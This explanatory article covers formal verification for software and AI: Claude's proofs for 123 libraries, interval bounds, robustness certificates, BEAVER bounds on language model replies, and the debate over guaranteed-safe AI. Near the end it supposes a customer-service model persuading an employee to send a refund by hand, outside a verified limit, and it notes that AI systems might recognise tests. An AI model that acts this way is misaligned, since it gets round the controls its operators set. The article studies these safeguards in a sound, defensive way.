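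Beckert and colleagues also found and fixed a bug that made their routine run forever on some lists that repeat a single value many times. They then completed the proof. The whole project took about four person-months. The program has about 900 lines and its main specification has only eight, but they added about 2,500 lines of annotations to guide the proof tool. The proof assumes that the computer does not run out of memory.

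### What the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee

AI has greatly reduced the work this kind of proof takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

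An entry point is a small test program that passes data to a library. Fuzzers normally run it on one generated file after another. For each of the 239 entry points, the proof instead covers every input under 64 MB, or more than 10^154,000,000 possible files. It guarantees that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

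Claude wrote the proofs and the proof checker Rocq verified them, so people have to trust Rocq, the model of the computer and the statement of what Claude proved, but not Claude's reasoning.

The statement does not require the library's output to be right. An image decoder that turned every photograph black could satisfy it, as long as it exited normally and no assertion failed. The proofs also do not cover library functions that the entry points do not use. This narrow scope helps explain how the project could cover so many libraries. Anthropic and Theorem took the properties from existing fuzz tests, and the requirement not to crash can apply to any program, whether it reads pictures or compresses files.

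The modelled computer also differs from the ones most users have. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip's team proved a property of a complete program on x86, which is harder to model. A routine that compares two pieces of text took 14 instructions in a RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version the team had to analyse. Their theorem assumes a specific processor and no outside interference, and it allows the program to crash while starting up.

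When proofs are easy to produce, deciding what to prove takes up a larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the black photographs illustrate the same problem.

### Interval bounds on a small network

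A neural network is also a program, and a tester can calculate how its output varies over a whole set of inputs. Suppose a network reads the brightness of two pixels, x and y, and calculates

a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

score = a − 2b

An input passes if its score is above zero. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, a is 1.1, b is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. To cover nearby inputs, the tester replaces each number with an interval. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, x is between 0.5 and 0.7 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a is between 0.9 and 1.3, and b is between 0 and 0.3. The score is at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, so all of the infinitely many inputs in the set pass.

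The calculation becomes inconclusive if each pixel can change by up to 0.2:

| Allowed change | Range of a | Range of b | Lower bound on the score | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

With the larger change, every input still passes, but the interval bound does not show it. The bound combines the lowest a, which requires x = 0.4, with the highest b, which requires x = 0.8, even though no single input has both.

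A tester can get an exact answer by splitting the set. If x is at most y, b is zero and the lowest score is 0.8. If x is greater than y, the score is 3y − x, which is at least 0.1. Both cases pass, so the proof succeeds. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could require 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Practical tools therefore combine tighter bounds with selective splitting.

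Looseness also builds up from layer to layer. Suppose each layer only rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, which leaves all distances unchanged. Interval bounds still widen by a factor of about 1.41 per layer, because they replace the rotated square of possible values with a larger upright square that contains it. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

Research groups compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, when there were 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a standard file format for specifications, which put numerical limits on a network's inputs and outputs.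 Such limits suit a score like the one above much better than they suit a requirement that a reply be helpful.

### Certificates around one image or text

The property usually proved for an image classifier is certified robustness, which means that no change within a stated limit alters the label. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture of a dog can go up or down by one brightness level. One proof, called a certificate, then covers up to 10^71,820 pictures. The proof doesn't require a formal definition of a dog, because it only compares labels. It doesn't show that the original label is right, or cover a photograph of another dog. Covering all realistic photographs with sets this small would take an impractical number of certificates.

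Similar methods work for word substitutions. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word in a film review and labels it positive if the total is above zero. If the review has 50 words and each has five permitted substitutes, there are 6^50, or about 10^39, versions of the review. The lowest possible total is the sum of the lowest scores at each position, so 300 scores are enough to check whether every version is labelled positive.

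Most language classifiers do more than add up scores. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and a tester can draw a box around the lists for a word and its substitutes, then calculate interval bounds. The box also contains points that match no word, which makes the bounds looser. The certificate covers only the listed substitutes, so unless these include deleting a word, it does not cover a review from which someone has removed "not".

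Randomised smoothing avoids calculating bounds through the network. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and uses the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, which must be above one half, it stays the winner for every image within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the probability of a label cannot differ much between them.

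The formula is a theorem, but the tester has to estimate p by sampling. If σ is 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to about 0.95. In both cases, there is a 0.1% chance that sampling luck produces a false certificate. Because the tester generates the noise, the certificate does not depend on what users send. However, it applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the original classifier.

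Smoothing works on large networks because it treats them as black boxes. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it on a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, which was certifiably right on 49% of test images for any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a change of that size shifts each color value by about a third of one brightness level.

### Bounds on a language model's replies

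*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds for language models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The input set is a single prompt, but the bounds cover every reply the model could give. The method requires a fixed program that decides whether a finished reply passes, such as a check for private email addresses.

BEAVER starts with the probabilities of all possible first tokens. It repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished reply and applies the check whenever a reply is complete. Suppose the replies that pass have a total probability of 95%, those that fail have 2%, and BEAVER has not yet resolved the other 3%. The probability of a passing reply is then between 95% and 98%. This range has no sampling error, and extending more replies can only narrow it.

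In tests on privacy, insecure code and toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did with the same budget. Certifying that a prompt is safe can take much more work. If a prompt must pass 99.9% of the time, finding failing replies with a total probability just over 0.1% is enough to prove it risky. Proving it safe requires finding passing replies with a total probability of at least 99.9%. When replies are long, that probability is divided among a very large number of them. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, even the most likely 100-token reply has a probability of about 0.003%.

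A bound for one prompt also does not apply to a reworded version. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sample prompts to make claims about many of them, which again requires a representative distribution.

Another approach is to use an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on very small, single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. If there are 64 possible numbers, a computer can easily check all 16.8 million lists of four, but not all of the roughly 10^36 lists of 20. An explanation of how the model compares numbers lets a proof cover many lists at once and derive a lower bound on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the proof is also a test of the explanation, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter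 proof.

The main difficulty was the part of the model's calculation that the explanation left out. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, the total shift is usually about 0.1, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 1. Such errors compound through the calculation. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases. By 2026, researchers had bounds that hold with certainty for models with 70 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, but they had bounds covering every input only for far smaller models.

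### Properties with no formal definition

Better tools might tighten the bounds, but they would not define "harmful" or "helpful". Even when a task has an exact specification, such as picking the largest number, a proof can fail because the bounds are loose. A customer-service model would have no complete specification even with unlimited computing power.

A developer can always replace harmfulness with a property that has an exact definition, such as that a reply never mentions bleach and ammonia together. This rule would forbid a useful warning not to mix them, but allow instructions for mixing them that called them "the first bottle" and "the second bottle". The developer could instead define harm with a trained classifier, which is also exact but includes every mistake the classifier makes. BEAVER accepts such a classifier, and Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative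 to the chosen check, because harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

Robustness certificates for images mostly avoid this problem by requiring only that the label stay the same. Requiring an identical reply would be too strict for free text, since two differently worded replies can both be right. A looser requirement needs a definition of when two replies mean the same thing.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

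In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. Such a proof would cover attackers' inputs and hold even if the AI could recognise tests. An untrusted AI could write the proof, as Claude did for the software libraries, because a separate program checks each step.

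In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who supports this approach, describes extracting the algorithm a network has learned and proving properties of that algorithm instead of the network. In a toy example, an automated tool extracted a network's algorithm for adding numbers and rewrote it as Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof applies to the deployed system if an operator runs the code in place of the network. For most of what a general-purpose model does, nobody has extracted such code or written the specification it would have to meet.

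Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof did not cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so removing all software faults would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

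Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to predict its effects on a human body with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A world model for misinformation would have to include the people who might read a chatbot's reply and what they might do with it.

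A reader's reply to Dickson points out that some proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That property is easier to specify because a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. However, this check would not stop someone from making a dangerous virus that is missing from the list. The narrow proposals avoid Dickson's objection only because they do not include the broader claim that the machine will do no harm.

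Dickson also expected that AI advances would not greatly help with formal models until it was too late. There is less reason to doubt AI's usefulness in this field after the 2026 software proofs, in which Claude did in weeks the kind of work that used to take experts years. But Dickson's main objection still stands, because those proofs concern programs on a modelled computer and do not supply a model of a human body or a definition of misinformation.

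### Proving a component around the model

A developer can also prove properties of a small program that limits what the model can do, without proving anything about the model itself. Suppose a customer-service model can request refunds, and a separate program decides whether to pay them. The developer might prove that this program never pays more than £100 at a time. The program could still pay £100 fifty times for the same order if the model kept requesting it. A better specification limits the total refunded on each order to the order's price.

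The proof treats the model's requests as arbitrary, so the limit holds for every prompt, image and hidden trigger, even if the developer replaces the model with a new version. However, the proof applies only if all payments go through the program and the program's record of prices and past refunds is correct. It does not cover a payment that the model persuades an employee to send by hand.

A program that refuses every refund also satisfies the limit. The developer can require the program to pay any request that meets stated rules, but someone still has to establish whether the goods arrived broken. If the model makes that judgement from a customer's message and photograph, the proof does not cover its errors. The proof also does not cover insults or false statements about the refund policy.

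*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but argues that it does not replace work on AI safety. The talk also argues that verified tools would struggle to compete with generally capable AI. A limit on refunds avoids this competition problem because the company keeps its general-purpose model, but it does not prevent a reply whose text is itself dangerous.
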